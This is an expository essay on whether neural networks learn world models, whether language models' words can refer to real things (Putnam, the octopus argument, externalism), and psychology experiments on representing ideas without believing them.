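Kenneth Li had already led the best-known search for a world model of this kind. In 2022 he, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network received only lists of moves, each recorded as the square where a player put a disc. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

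The researchers used probes fitted to the network's activity to tell which squares were empty and what colour disc was on each of the others. They then altered the activity until the probe's output for a chosen disc switched to the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on a board with that disc flipped.

This comes close to meeting the full definition. A list of moves does not directly show the colour of a disc, which may have flipped several times since it was played. The task required the network only to output a move, not to report the board. The interventions show that the board representation affects those moves. Whether the representation is simple depends partly on how we describe the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked much better when discs were labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn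 it was, than when they were labelled black or white. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, later studies found the network using brittle rules of thumb alongside its model.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave language models the names of places and used linear probes to recover latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. Other probes recovered dates, such as those of historical figures. It is less clear that the models learned a map of the world in the sense of the definition. Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before they call the map learned.

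### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Newton's law also lets us answer questions that the ellipses alone do not, such as how hard the Sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law. They simulated ten million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

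They then finetuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training examples. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best fit the force strengths the network predicted. It found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

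Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They labelled every board position 0 or 1 at random and finetuned networks on small samples of these labels. If a network relied on the board, it should give the same label to two different lists of moves that led to the same position. A network pre-trained on Othello games scored 0.703 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an identical network without that training scored 0.708. On a second measure, of whether the network distinguished different positions, pre-training on games lowered the score from 0.843 to 0.624.

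Their explanation is that networks tend to treat positions with the same legal moves alike. When they finetuned one type of network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the 2022 interventions, because a network can use a partial representation of the board to predict moves without relying on that representation when it learns an unrelated task.

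In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result partly to how Vafa's team turned coordinates into tokens. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated representations, so the network had to learn which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, and without good distances it could hardly recover a law that depends on distance.

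They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to past positions so that small errors would not build up. A network that received up to 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The reverse was true of a network that received only the last two positions, which represented the force with an *R*² of about 0.999. The networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions, so the best predictor was closer to Kepler's description of the orbit's shape than to Newton's account of the force.

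The result for two positions is partly built into the task. Over a short time step, the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one is nearly proportional to the acceleration, and therefore to the force on a given planet. A network that predicts the next position from the last two therefore has to calculate something close to the force. It is doubtful that such a representation is emergent in Li and colleagues' sense. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which cannot show that the network uses the information the probes detect.

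Still, their experiment shows that we have to specify what a world model represents. The shape of an orbit is a fact about the world, and a network that represents it has enough information to predict where the planet will be next month. If another star passed close by, the ellipse would no longer help. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would handle such changes better.

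In another 2026 experiment, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues tried to improve networks' world models by changing what the networks predict. They started from an earlier finding by Vafa's team about networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes. Those networks predicted the next step almost perfectly but had no coherent street map, and small disturbances led them to produce impossible routes. Zhong and colleagues found that predicting several steps at once makes a network represent places more alike if they lead to the same destination, but can also create false connections. They trained a tiny network on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which appeared in neither route, because C and D both lead to E. They reduced such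 errors by also training the network's predicted internal states to match the states it reached later in the route.

### The same answers from different models

Even if a system has a world model, we may not be able to tell which one from its correct answers. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works and how the results vary with blood pressure. Doctors then want its advice for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The paper gives two causal models that agree on every frequency in the AI's experience. For the new patients, the first model implies success rates of 20% for one treatment and 80% for the other, while the second implies 80% and 40%. Two AIs with these models would give the same advice until the second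 drug came into use, and opposite advice afterwards.

Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of a world model when the questions are few or the conditions never change. They are stronger evidence when there are too many questions to memorize and the conditions vary, but the most direct evidence comes from finding a model inside a system and changing it. By that standard the Othello network has a world model, though a partial one that is better suited to finding legal moves than to anything else. The interventions don't show whether the network believes in the board, because a network that only supposed there was a board, in order to work out the next move, could respond to a flipped disc in the same way.

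## Can its words be about the real world at all?

A system could contain an accurate model of the tide and still print marks that mean nothing. The answer "High water at Dover is at 11:42" can be true only if "Dover" refers to the town. Suppose the wind scratched the same marks into the sand on a beach nobody has ever visited. They would match the tide table, but they would not be a true statement about Dover, because nobody would have stated anything.

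A person might still learn something from marks that state nothing, as a forester learns a tree's age by counting its rings. So whether an AI's answers mean anything is a separate question from whether people can learn the truth by reading them.

### Putnam's brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described the best-known example of a speaker whose words are not about the real world. A brain floats in a vat, and a computer sends its nerve endings the signals a body would normally send. The brain seems to see trees and to talk about them. In Putnam's version, nobody built the machinery. The universe happens to consist of brains in vats and the computer that runs them, so no brain has ever encountered a tree or anyone who had seen one.

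Putnam first argues that resemblance does not make one thing refer to another. If an ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill, it has not drawn Churchill, whom it has never seen. Putnam then extends this to words and mental images. The vat brain's thought "there is a tree" may feel exactly like yours, but your word refers to trees because you have seen some, or learned the word from people who had. The vat brain's word "tree" is connected only to the computer's signals, so at most it refers to something in the simulated scenery, or to the part of the program that produces it.

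Putnam then used the argument against the sceptic. When the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" refers at most to vats in the simulated scenery, and it is not in one of those, so the sentence is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it remains far from clear what this proves. One limit is that if surgeons had put your brain in a vat last week, your word "tree" would presumably still refer to real trees, because you would have learned it from them.

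In the same chapter Putnam applied the point to machines. He imagined one that converses well about apples using rules that lead only from sentences to other sentences. Two such machines could keep discussing apples with each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. The programmers had seen apples, but Putnam thought this link was too weak to make the machine's words refer to them, because the machine would talk the same way if apples ceased to exist.

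### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar case about language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it learns to predict the second islander's replies. One day it cuts the cable and sends its own replies to the first islander.

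The octopus handles small talk well. Then the first islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how to improve it. The octopus can send back something vague and encouraging, but it cannot work out what the device would do because it has never learned what "rope" or "coconut" refers to.

The argument behind the story starts by defining meaning as a relation between the form of an expression (its letters or sounds) and something outside language that a speaker uses it to communicate. The octopus receives only forms, and no quantity of them will show it what they are used to communicate. A language model's training text also consists only of forms, so the model cannot learn meaning from it.

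The story combines a claim about competence with a claim about meaning. The claim about competence looks much weaker now, because a chatbot gives sensible advice about catapults and the Othello network formed a partial model of a board from lists of moves alone. But someone could accept all this and still hold that "coconut" refers to nothing when the chatbot uses it.

### Words with a history

Putnam himself helped develop a theory that could explain how language models' words refer to real things. In the 1970s, he and Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, argued that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, a position called externalism. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) illustrate it with a student called Luke. Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence that wrongly credits Peano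 with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts the claim to a friend.

Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Kurt Gödel, who did prove the theorem. If beliefs fixed reference, Luke's word would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. The word's history connects it to Peano. On Kripke's simplified picture, someone once gave Peano the name, and speakers passed it on until Luke picked it up by reading a line of text.

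Putnam's own example was Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different substance, XYZ, fills its lakes and falls as rain. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But our word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been using the word for. What a word refers to can also depend on living experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech, because they use "beech" for whatever tree the experts call a beech.

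If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, perhaps a language model can do so after training on the same sentence. As Mandelkern and Linzen put it, the model's inputs are forms with histories of use, rather than bare forms, and those histories can fix reference even if the model has no access to them. This partly avoids Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which is about whether a system could learn the relation between words and things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words stand in that relation, which requires much less. They do not claim that their argument is decisive. A model's words inherit their reference only if the model belongs to the community that uses them, and they leave open whether it does.

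Their last example is close to Putnam's vat. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. In time he uses it much as anyone would. They think most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. He differs from the vat brain because the messages he reads are written by real people, with real trees and mathematicians in their past.

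A speaker can refer to something even if he would not notice its disappearance. A prisoner who has had no news for twenty years would not notice if Dover fell into the sea, but he can still talk about Dover. Putnam would object that a text-trained machine would not notice if the things it talks about disappeared. That would make the machine badly informed, but it would not stop its words from referring to those things.

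Goldstein and Levinstein defend a related claim in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that a model's internal states can represent the world even if the model has no senses. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes activity in the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to that activity. A state can also represent something that did not cause it. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading and a fall in air pressure causes both.

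They have no firm view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult, but they think the story leaves out the possibility that a capable enough reader of text could form hypotheses about what produced it, much as scientists infer things too small to see from patterns they can observe. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on the outputs of hidden processes and found that the networks' internal activity reflected the structure of those processes. They also point out that the objection applies only to systems that receive nothing but text, and many current models also take in images.

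### The argument from missing intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism and still conclude that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing. Their premises are that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so her listeners naturally take "bat" to mean that. If it did, her sentence would be true. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false, which implies that her intention settled what "bat" meant.

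They find the same dependence in words like "tall", which may mean tall for a five-year-old or for an adult, and "she", which may refer to either of two women. They then extend the argument to all words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one it belongs to. The necessary intentions need not be conscious; it is enough that a thought containing Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say the sentence.

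Hattangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how language models process text. Text is divided into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, so tokens need not match units of meaning. The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the sentence is about caves or cricket. Training only adjusts the model to predict further tokens. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that nothing inside the network registers which kind of data it has received.

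The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the word's code is the same only at the start. As Millière and Buckner note, the model's layers refine the code according to the surrounding words, so later activity at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This difference could help separate the two meanings, as Sita's two concepts do. Hattangadi and Schoubye can answer that this activity consists of lists of numbers, which are also open to many interpretations.

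They also imagine a language, English\*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If text in the two languages had the same statistics, a model trained on either would end up with the same weights. They conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns that accompany intelligible text, not to whether it is intelligible. That may be right, but people on Earth and Twin Earth were also alike inside and still referred to different liquids. An externalist can say that the two models' words refer to different things because their training texts have different histories.

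A better objection to the externalist comes from Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be very slight, since small children manage it, but they do not settle whether a language model can have it.

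Others argue that a model can borrow a name's reference without intending to. Millière and Buckner report Koch's argument that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue past patterns of use. Pepp argues that borrowing a reference never required an intention. Neither proposal easily covers new names, a difficulty that Lederman and Mahowald raised. Language models seem able to invent names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just made out of text characters, and a new name has no history to borrow from. The externalist case is therefore stronger for an established name like "Dover" than for one a model has just invented.

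### What the reader can learn

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, but they concede that people can use them to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. You read the sentence as if a competent English speaker had written it, and you take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would be irrelevant and false if it meant the sports equipment. You gain a true belief about bats. Hattangadi and Schoubye call the meaning you supply *ersatz meaning*.

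They add that you cannot have learned this from testimony, since nobody asserted anything, and they leave open how a reader could be justified in relying on such outputs. The barometer suggests one way. We rely on it to predict storms, without testimony, because its readings have been accurate and we know roughly why. A captain could rely on an AI's tide times for the same sort of reason, whether or not "11:42" meant anything before she read it.

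Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar position by asking what these models are models *of*. He prefers a theory of representation on which the answer depends on norms of appropriate use. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if somebody uses it to navigate Brussels. Developers apply such norms to language models when they filter out training text they consider poor and reward responses they consider suitable. Ruyant concludes that a model represents a class of appropriate texts. When it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", its output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical object.

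Nobody has written most of the texts in question. According to Ruyant, a chat with a language model is therefore a fiction in which the user imagines a conversation and the model helps work out how it would go. On this view, only the user's imagination connects the words to the world. The fiction can become real, just as engineers can imagine a bridge that is later built. If a student hands in a generated essay, for example, it becomes an actual text, and the student is responsible for it as its author.

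Ruyant allows that people can draw conclusions about the world from a model of text, because the text reflects the world. But he considers it misuse to take the model's outputs as direct descriptions of the world, like using the Lisbon map in Brussels. This is hard to reconcile with his own theory, in which makers and established practice set the norms. Developers now reward many answers for being correct, and people routinely ask chatbots for facts. If asking chatbots for facts has become an accepted use, their outputs may represent the world under his theory.

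Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also locates meaning on the reader's side, but without treating the conversation as fiction. Fenoglio starts from Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from their role in shared activities, which he called language games. On this view, following a rule means taking part in a practice where other people can correct you and ask you to justify what you did, so a machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a language model, only the human enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output has practical standing only if a human takes it up.

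A more capable model would not change this, because Fenoglio's criterion concerns a position within a practice, which no test of behaviour could detect. The account leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI such a position. It explains well why nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for a shipwreck, but it needs to distinguish two kinds of correctness. Readers may decide what "11:42" counts as claiming, but whether the claim is true depends on the water, and a ship whose captain accepted the wrong time will still run aground.

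### What "Dover" refers to in each system

The text-only system is most like the octopus. It has no model of the sea, but by Mandelkern and Linzen's argument its words can still refer, just as Luke could refer to Peano without a model of Peano's life. If the system belongs to our linguistic community, its wrong tide times are false statements about Dover. Hattangadi and Schoubye would call them meaningless, and Ruyant would call them fiction.

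Unlike the octopus, which could not help with the catapult, the uncommitted system could recalculate the tide if engineers built a new barrier. It is connected to Dover through the people who measured the Channel and entered the figures. If a random number generator had produced the same figures by chance, the system would still print 11:42, but its model would only resemble Dover without representing it, as the ant's trail resembles Churchill. Ruyant's objection largely does not apply to this system, because he accepts that a model trained on data about molecules represents molecules, and a model built on measurements of the sea is similar. The system still has no intention to communicate, so for Hattangadi and Schoubye its printed answer has only the meaning that a reader gives it.

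On the externalist view, the disbelieving system's word "Dover" refers to Dover even if the system thinks it names a pattern in its own inputs, which would be a mistake like Luke's. If the system then replies that there is no tide at Dover, it says something false about a real town. The argument from missing intentions could affect this system in an unusual way, because Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker has to expect her words to be understood, by an audience or at least by her future self. A system that believes it is all that exists can expect only its future self to understand it, while one that believes it is in a simulation may still expect somebody else to.

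The difficult word for the unlocated system is "next", because the history of English does not connect it to a particular afternoon the way it connects "Dover" to a town. Hattangadi and Schoubye mention in passing that such words in an output may take their interpretation from the user's question. If so, when someone on the quay asks for the next high tide and the system prints "11:42", the question determines which tide the answer is about, even though the system has no information about the date.

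## Can a human mind represent something without believing it?

Someone who reads in a novel that smugglers have blown up Dover harbour understands the sentence without believing it, and so does not cancel a ferry booking. This fits Frege's distinction between grasping a thought and judging it true, but Frege was writing about logic, and people's minds might not work that way. Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries disagreed about whether we can have an idea without believing it, and since 1990 psychologists have tried to settle this by experiment.

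### Descartes, Spinoza and Hume

Descartes thought that representing an idea and believing it involve different faculties. The intellect presents the idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or does neither. In the fourth of his *Meditations*, he used this division to explain why people make mistakes. The intellect understands only some things clearly, but the will can assent to anything, so we go wrong when we assent to what we don't clearly understand. Descartes thought we could always withhold assent in such cases and so avoid error.

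Baruch Spinoza denied that assenting to an idea is a separate act from having it. In his *Ethics* (1677) he argued that to think of a winged horse is already to affirm wings of a horse. A mind that had this idea and no others would take the horse to be present. Adults don't, because they have other ideas that rule it out. To suspend judgement, Spinoza thought, is only to notice that our idea of something is inadequate. Lin, in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, finds difficulties in Spinoza's official argument that we affirm every idea. Some recent interpreters try to avoid them by equating affirmation with the mind's striving to preserve itself. Lin rejects this because it loses the connection Spinoza made between affirming something and taking it to be true.

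The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed with Descartes that we can have an idea without believing it, but he did not think belief was an act of will. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he held that believing an idea means conceiving it in a livelier way. If one person reads a book as fiction and another as true history, both receive the same ideas in the same order, but the second reader conceives them with more force.

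One difficulty is that a frightening film can be far more vivid than a railway timetable, although we believe only the timetable. Hume partly conceded this in an appendix. He wrote that belief *feels* different from fiction and tried several words for the difference, including "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", but was not satisfied with any of them.

### Gilbert's interrupted readers

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared Descartes's and Spinoza's theories of belief to two ways of running a library. In Descartes's library, the staff read each new book and give it a red tag if it is fiction or a blue tag if it is not, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. In Spinoza's library, the staff tag only the fiction. This saves work, but a new novel looks exactly like non-fiction until somebody reads it. Given enough time, both libraries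 sort their books correctly. To tell the libraries apart, we would have to slip in a novel, distract the staff before they could tag it, and then ask them what kind of book it was.

In the first experiment, 35 students believed they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. They saw 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge the sentences from prior knowledge. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they had to say whether each sentence had been true, false, unlabelled or never shown.

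In the second experiment, 20 students watched silent videos of smiling men, with labels stating whether each man's happiness was real. This time the interruption was a slightly harder task, judging whether a tone was high or low. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Item | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
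| Real happiness | 60% | 65% |
| Faked happiness | 65% | 35% |

As Spinoza's theory implies, interruptions made people more likely to remember false sentences as true, but not true sentences as false. In the first experiment, students took false sentences for true ones 33% of the time after an interruption, compared with 21% without one.

In half the trials of the second experiment, the label came before the face. If people assume that others are sincere until they learn otherwise, a warning that the next smile is fake should let them drop that assumption. But the warning made students no less likely to remember an interrupted fake smile as real.

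In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an invented animal called a glark and then either judged sentences about it or read them as quickly as possible. Speed-reading a false sentence made them more likely to accept it about ten seconds later. They correctly rejected 75.5% of the false sentences they had speed-read, compared with 83.1% of those they had not seen before.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether false statements could also affect a decision. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, in which black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants were distracted by having to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Participants then recommended prison terms of 0 to 20 years. According to Read the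 Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, distracted participants recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 years when they made it seem less serious; undistracted participants recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years.

These differences are large, but the evidence from 1990 is weaker than it looks. In each of the first two experiments, every participant saw only two false items with an interruption, so the figures of 35% depend on very few answers. The memory tests also came after the whole series of items, so they can't directly measure what anyone believed in the first second after reading a sentence.

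### Informative falsehoods and lucky guesses

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that Gilbert got his result because his Hopi sentences told people little when false. If you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you have learned almost nothing, because it could be anything else. By contrast, if you learn that George does not own a television, you can store that as something positive, perhaps that he is unusual or bookish, instead of storing the original sentence with a "false" tag.

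Twenty students saw photographs of people with statements about them, each labelled true or false. Interrupting the students made them worse at remembering which statements were false, as Gilbert had found, but only when the false version of a statement was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast". Interruption had no effect on this memory when the false version was informative.

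A second experiment measured how quickly 16 other students could recognise a word. People recognise "optimist" faster if they have just read something that brought the idea to mind. After a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", students recognised the related word in 626 milliseconds on average if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false, and 698 if they did not yet know. They were significantly slower when they did not yet know than when they knew the statement was true. This is a problem for Spinoza's theory, because if the students had believed the statement on reading it, they should still have believed it, as nobody had given them a reason to reject it.

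Background knowledge can also help people reject false statements. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* mentions evidence that people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted.

Another explanation of Gilbert's results is that the interrupted participants were unsure and guessed. Most of what people tell us is true, so "true" is a sensible guess. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, asked participants to judge whether speakers were telling the truth. Participants leaned towards "true" in the first moments when they had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer that they were unsure. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, repeated Gilbert's interruption method with about 80 students and found the same pattern. They also point out that police officers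 tend to think suspects are lying, which is hard to explain if everybody starts by believing.

This objection fits Gilbert's second experiment better than the first, because the students who judged smiles had only two possible answers, while those who learned Hopi words could also press a button marked "no information". That button was for sentences that had come without a label, so a student who had forgotten the label might not have used it. Gilbert and colleagues also considered whether students were guessing. They found that students who wrongly called an interrupted false sentence true took no longer to answer than students who made the same mistake without an interruption. They took this as evidence that the students were not uncertain, although someone who relies on a rule of thumb may guess quickly.

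To separate memory from guessing, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used a statistical model in studies published in 2013 and 2019. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, explain a version of it. Suppose a person recognises a claim that came with the label "true". With probability *d* she remembers the label. Otherwise she has to guess, first whether the claim had a label at all (probability *f* that she guesses it did) and then whether the label was "true" (probability *t*). The chance that she answers correctly is

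$$P(\text{correct}) = d + (1-d)\,f\,t.$$

For claims labelled "false", *d* is the chance of remembering that label, and 1 − *t* replaces *t*.

Nadarevic and Bell showed invented advertising claims to 208 people. One group saw mostly claims labelled true and the other mostly claims labelled false. In the second group, the estimated chance of remembering the label was 0.61 for "true" and 0.57 for "false". But this group had learned to expect falsehoods, so about three in four of their guesses were "false". These estimates predict correct answers for 69% of the recognised true claims and 81% of the recognised false ones. Guessing accounts for the whole gap, since the estimate for memory was slightly higher for "true", so judging by the scores alone would wrongly suggest that people remember falsity better.

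In both groups, memory for the labels "true" and "false" did not differ significantly. If people stored only falsity, as in Spinoza's library, they should have confused claims labelled "true" with unlabelled claims, but they remembered "true" much better than the absence of a label. Nadarevic and Erdfelder had found in most of their experiments that people remembered truth and falsity equally well. With Hopi sentences, undistracted participants remembered truth better than falsity.

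Plausibility affects guessing too. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, showed 328 people statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", which is true. People who recognised a statement but had forgotten whether it was labelled "true" or "false" were much less likely to guess "true" if the statement was implausible. For implausible statements, people remembered the label "true" more often than "false", presumably because "true" had surprised them. We would not expect this if the mind marked only falsehoods.

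### Where the dispute stands

The evidence now favours Descartes's view that people can understand a claim without believing it. But the experiments that separate memory from guessing mainly measure which labels people store, and Nadarevic and Bell did not distract their participants. These experiments would not detect a belief that lasted half a second and left no trace.

Other results suggest that people believe things very easily. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) adapted the crime reports from Gilbert's 1993 study for listeners. One voice read the true statements and another read the false ones. False statements that made a crime seem worse led to harsher judgements, and the effect was about the same whether or not the listeners were distracted. This supports Gilbert's view that statements labelled as false influence people, but not his explanation that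 they do so mainly when people lack the attention to reject them. A statement may also influence listeners who don't believe it, for instance by giving them a bad impression of the accused.

*Illusory implications* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who had come across a statement in passing changed their opinions about what followed from it. For example, reading that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 affected whether they thought it had continued through the world wars. The researchers regard this as support for Gilbert, because familiarity alone would not explain why people also became less willing to accept statements that contradicted the first one. *Processing of veracity cues* found that people's confidence was raised when they mistook information labelled false for true, which would not be expected if they were only guessing. Both findings are compatible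 with a mind that usually accepts what it reads but can also not accept it.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a modern form of Spinoza's theory, according to which just reading the words "dogs are made of paper" makes you briefly believe it. *Biased by our imaginings* objects that this changes what "belief" means. We normally call something a belief to explain what a person goes on to say and do, and a belief that lasts half a second explains very little of either.

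Descartes and Spinoza disagree about how people come to represent an idea without believing it, so their dispute also matters less than it first appears to the question of whether people can. Gilbert's readers could reject a sentence once they had time, and they still understood it afterwards. So even on his theory, people represent many ideas without believing them, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese.

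### How pretence works

When people pretend, they keep up a representation for minutes or hours while knowing it is false. Children start doing this before they are two, when they are still learning what ordinary objects are. The psychologist Alan Leslie asked why a toddler who watches her mother talk into a banana doesn't conclude that some bananas are telephones.

Leslie proposed in *Pretense and Representation* (1987) that children can do this through a process he called decoupling. A child has a primary representation meant to describe the situation accurately, such as "this is a banana". To pretend, her mind copies a representation, such as "it is a telephone", and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. These suspend its usual connections to truth and existence, so it can't overwrite what she knows about bananas. Her mind then links the copy to a person and an object, as in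 Mother is pretending, of this banana, that "it is a telephone".

In a later experiment, Leslie held a pretend tea party with two-year-olds. A child "filled" two toy cups from an empty bottle. Leslie then picked up one cup, turned it upside down, shook it and put it back beside the other. When he asked which cup was empty, the children pointed to the one he had turned over. Both cups had been empty and dry throughout, so the children could not have found the answer by looking. They had to use what they knew about real liquids to work out what would have happened to the tea, without believing there was any tea.

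In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich explained how a mind might represent something without believing it. They describe the mind as a set of "boxes", each standing for a role that representations can play in thinking and acting. Representations in the belief box guide what a person does. Nichols and Stich add a "possible world box", which holds a description of how things would be if some assumption were true.

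At the tea party, the child starts by putting into this box the premise that there is tea in both cups. Her mind then adds what she already believes about cups, liquids and gravity. If these beliefs went in unaltered, the box would also contain "both cups are empty", which contradicts the premise. A mechanism that Nichols and Stich call the updater therefore removes whatever conflicts with the premise. The same mechanism revises our ordinary beliefs when we learn something new. When Leslie turns over a cup, the child adds that event to the box and uses her usual reasoning to conclude that this cup is now empty and the other is still full.

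She could not work out by inference alone whether the tea is hot or which guest is a princess. A further mechanism, the script elaborator, fills in such details. Nichols and Stich explain why she lifts an empty cup to her lips by supposing that she wants to behave roughly as she would if the description in the box were true. This desire and her beliefs about what the box contains are enough to produce the action, so she doesn't have to believe that there is tea.

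Leslie thinks that a child who pretends needs some concept of pretending, because the concept is part of the representation. Nichols and Stich think that she needs only the extra box for pretend representations. In their account, these representations have the same content and form as beliefs, but the child takes a different attitude to them. Other philosophers, including David Velleman, object to their account of how pretending leads to action, because a child absorbed in being an elephant does not seem to be studying how elephants behave and then copying them. Velleman proposed that imagining can move us to act directly, much as belief does.

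People do not always keep pretence and belief separate. After young children had seen that a box was empty, Paul Harris and colleagues asked them to imagine a creature inside it. When left alone with the box, many of the children touched it or looked inside, and some admitted they had wondered whether a creature was there. Adults can react similarly. Visitors who step onto the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, or they would stay off it, but many still feel that they are about to fall.

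### Telling imagining from seeing

Picturing a tree uses many of the same brain areas as seeing one, so the brain needs some way to tell the two apart. In 1910 the American psychologist Cheves Perky showed that people can mistake seeing for imagining. She asked them to imagine objects such as a banana on a screen, while a hidden projector cast a faint picture of the same object. They described the picture as something they had imagined, and some were surprised that the banana was upright when they had meant to imagine it lying flat.

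Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming considered two ways the brain might distinguish imagining from seeing. It might keep track of our intention to imagine and discount whatever we produce on purpose, or it might judge by the strength of the image, since imagined images are usually weaker than seen ones. This is hard to test because participants soon realise that some of the images are real. For *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Dijkstra and Fleming therefore recruited more than 600 people online and tested each only once. Participants imagined a pattern of tilted lines while looking at visual noise, like the static on an old television. On the last trial, a real pattern slowly faded in for some of them, and the researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything real.

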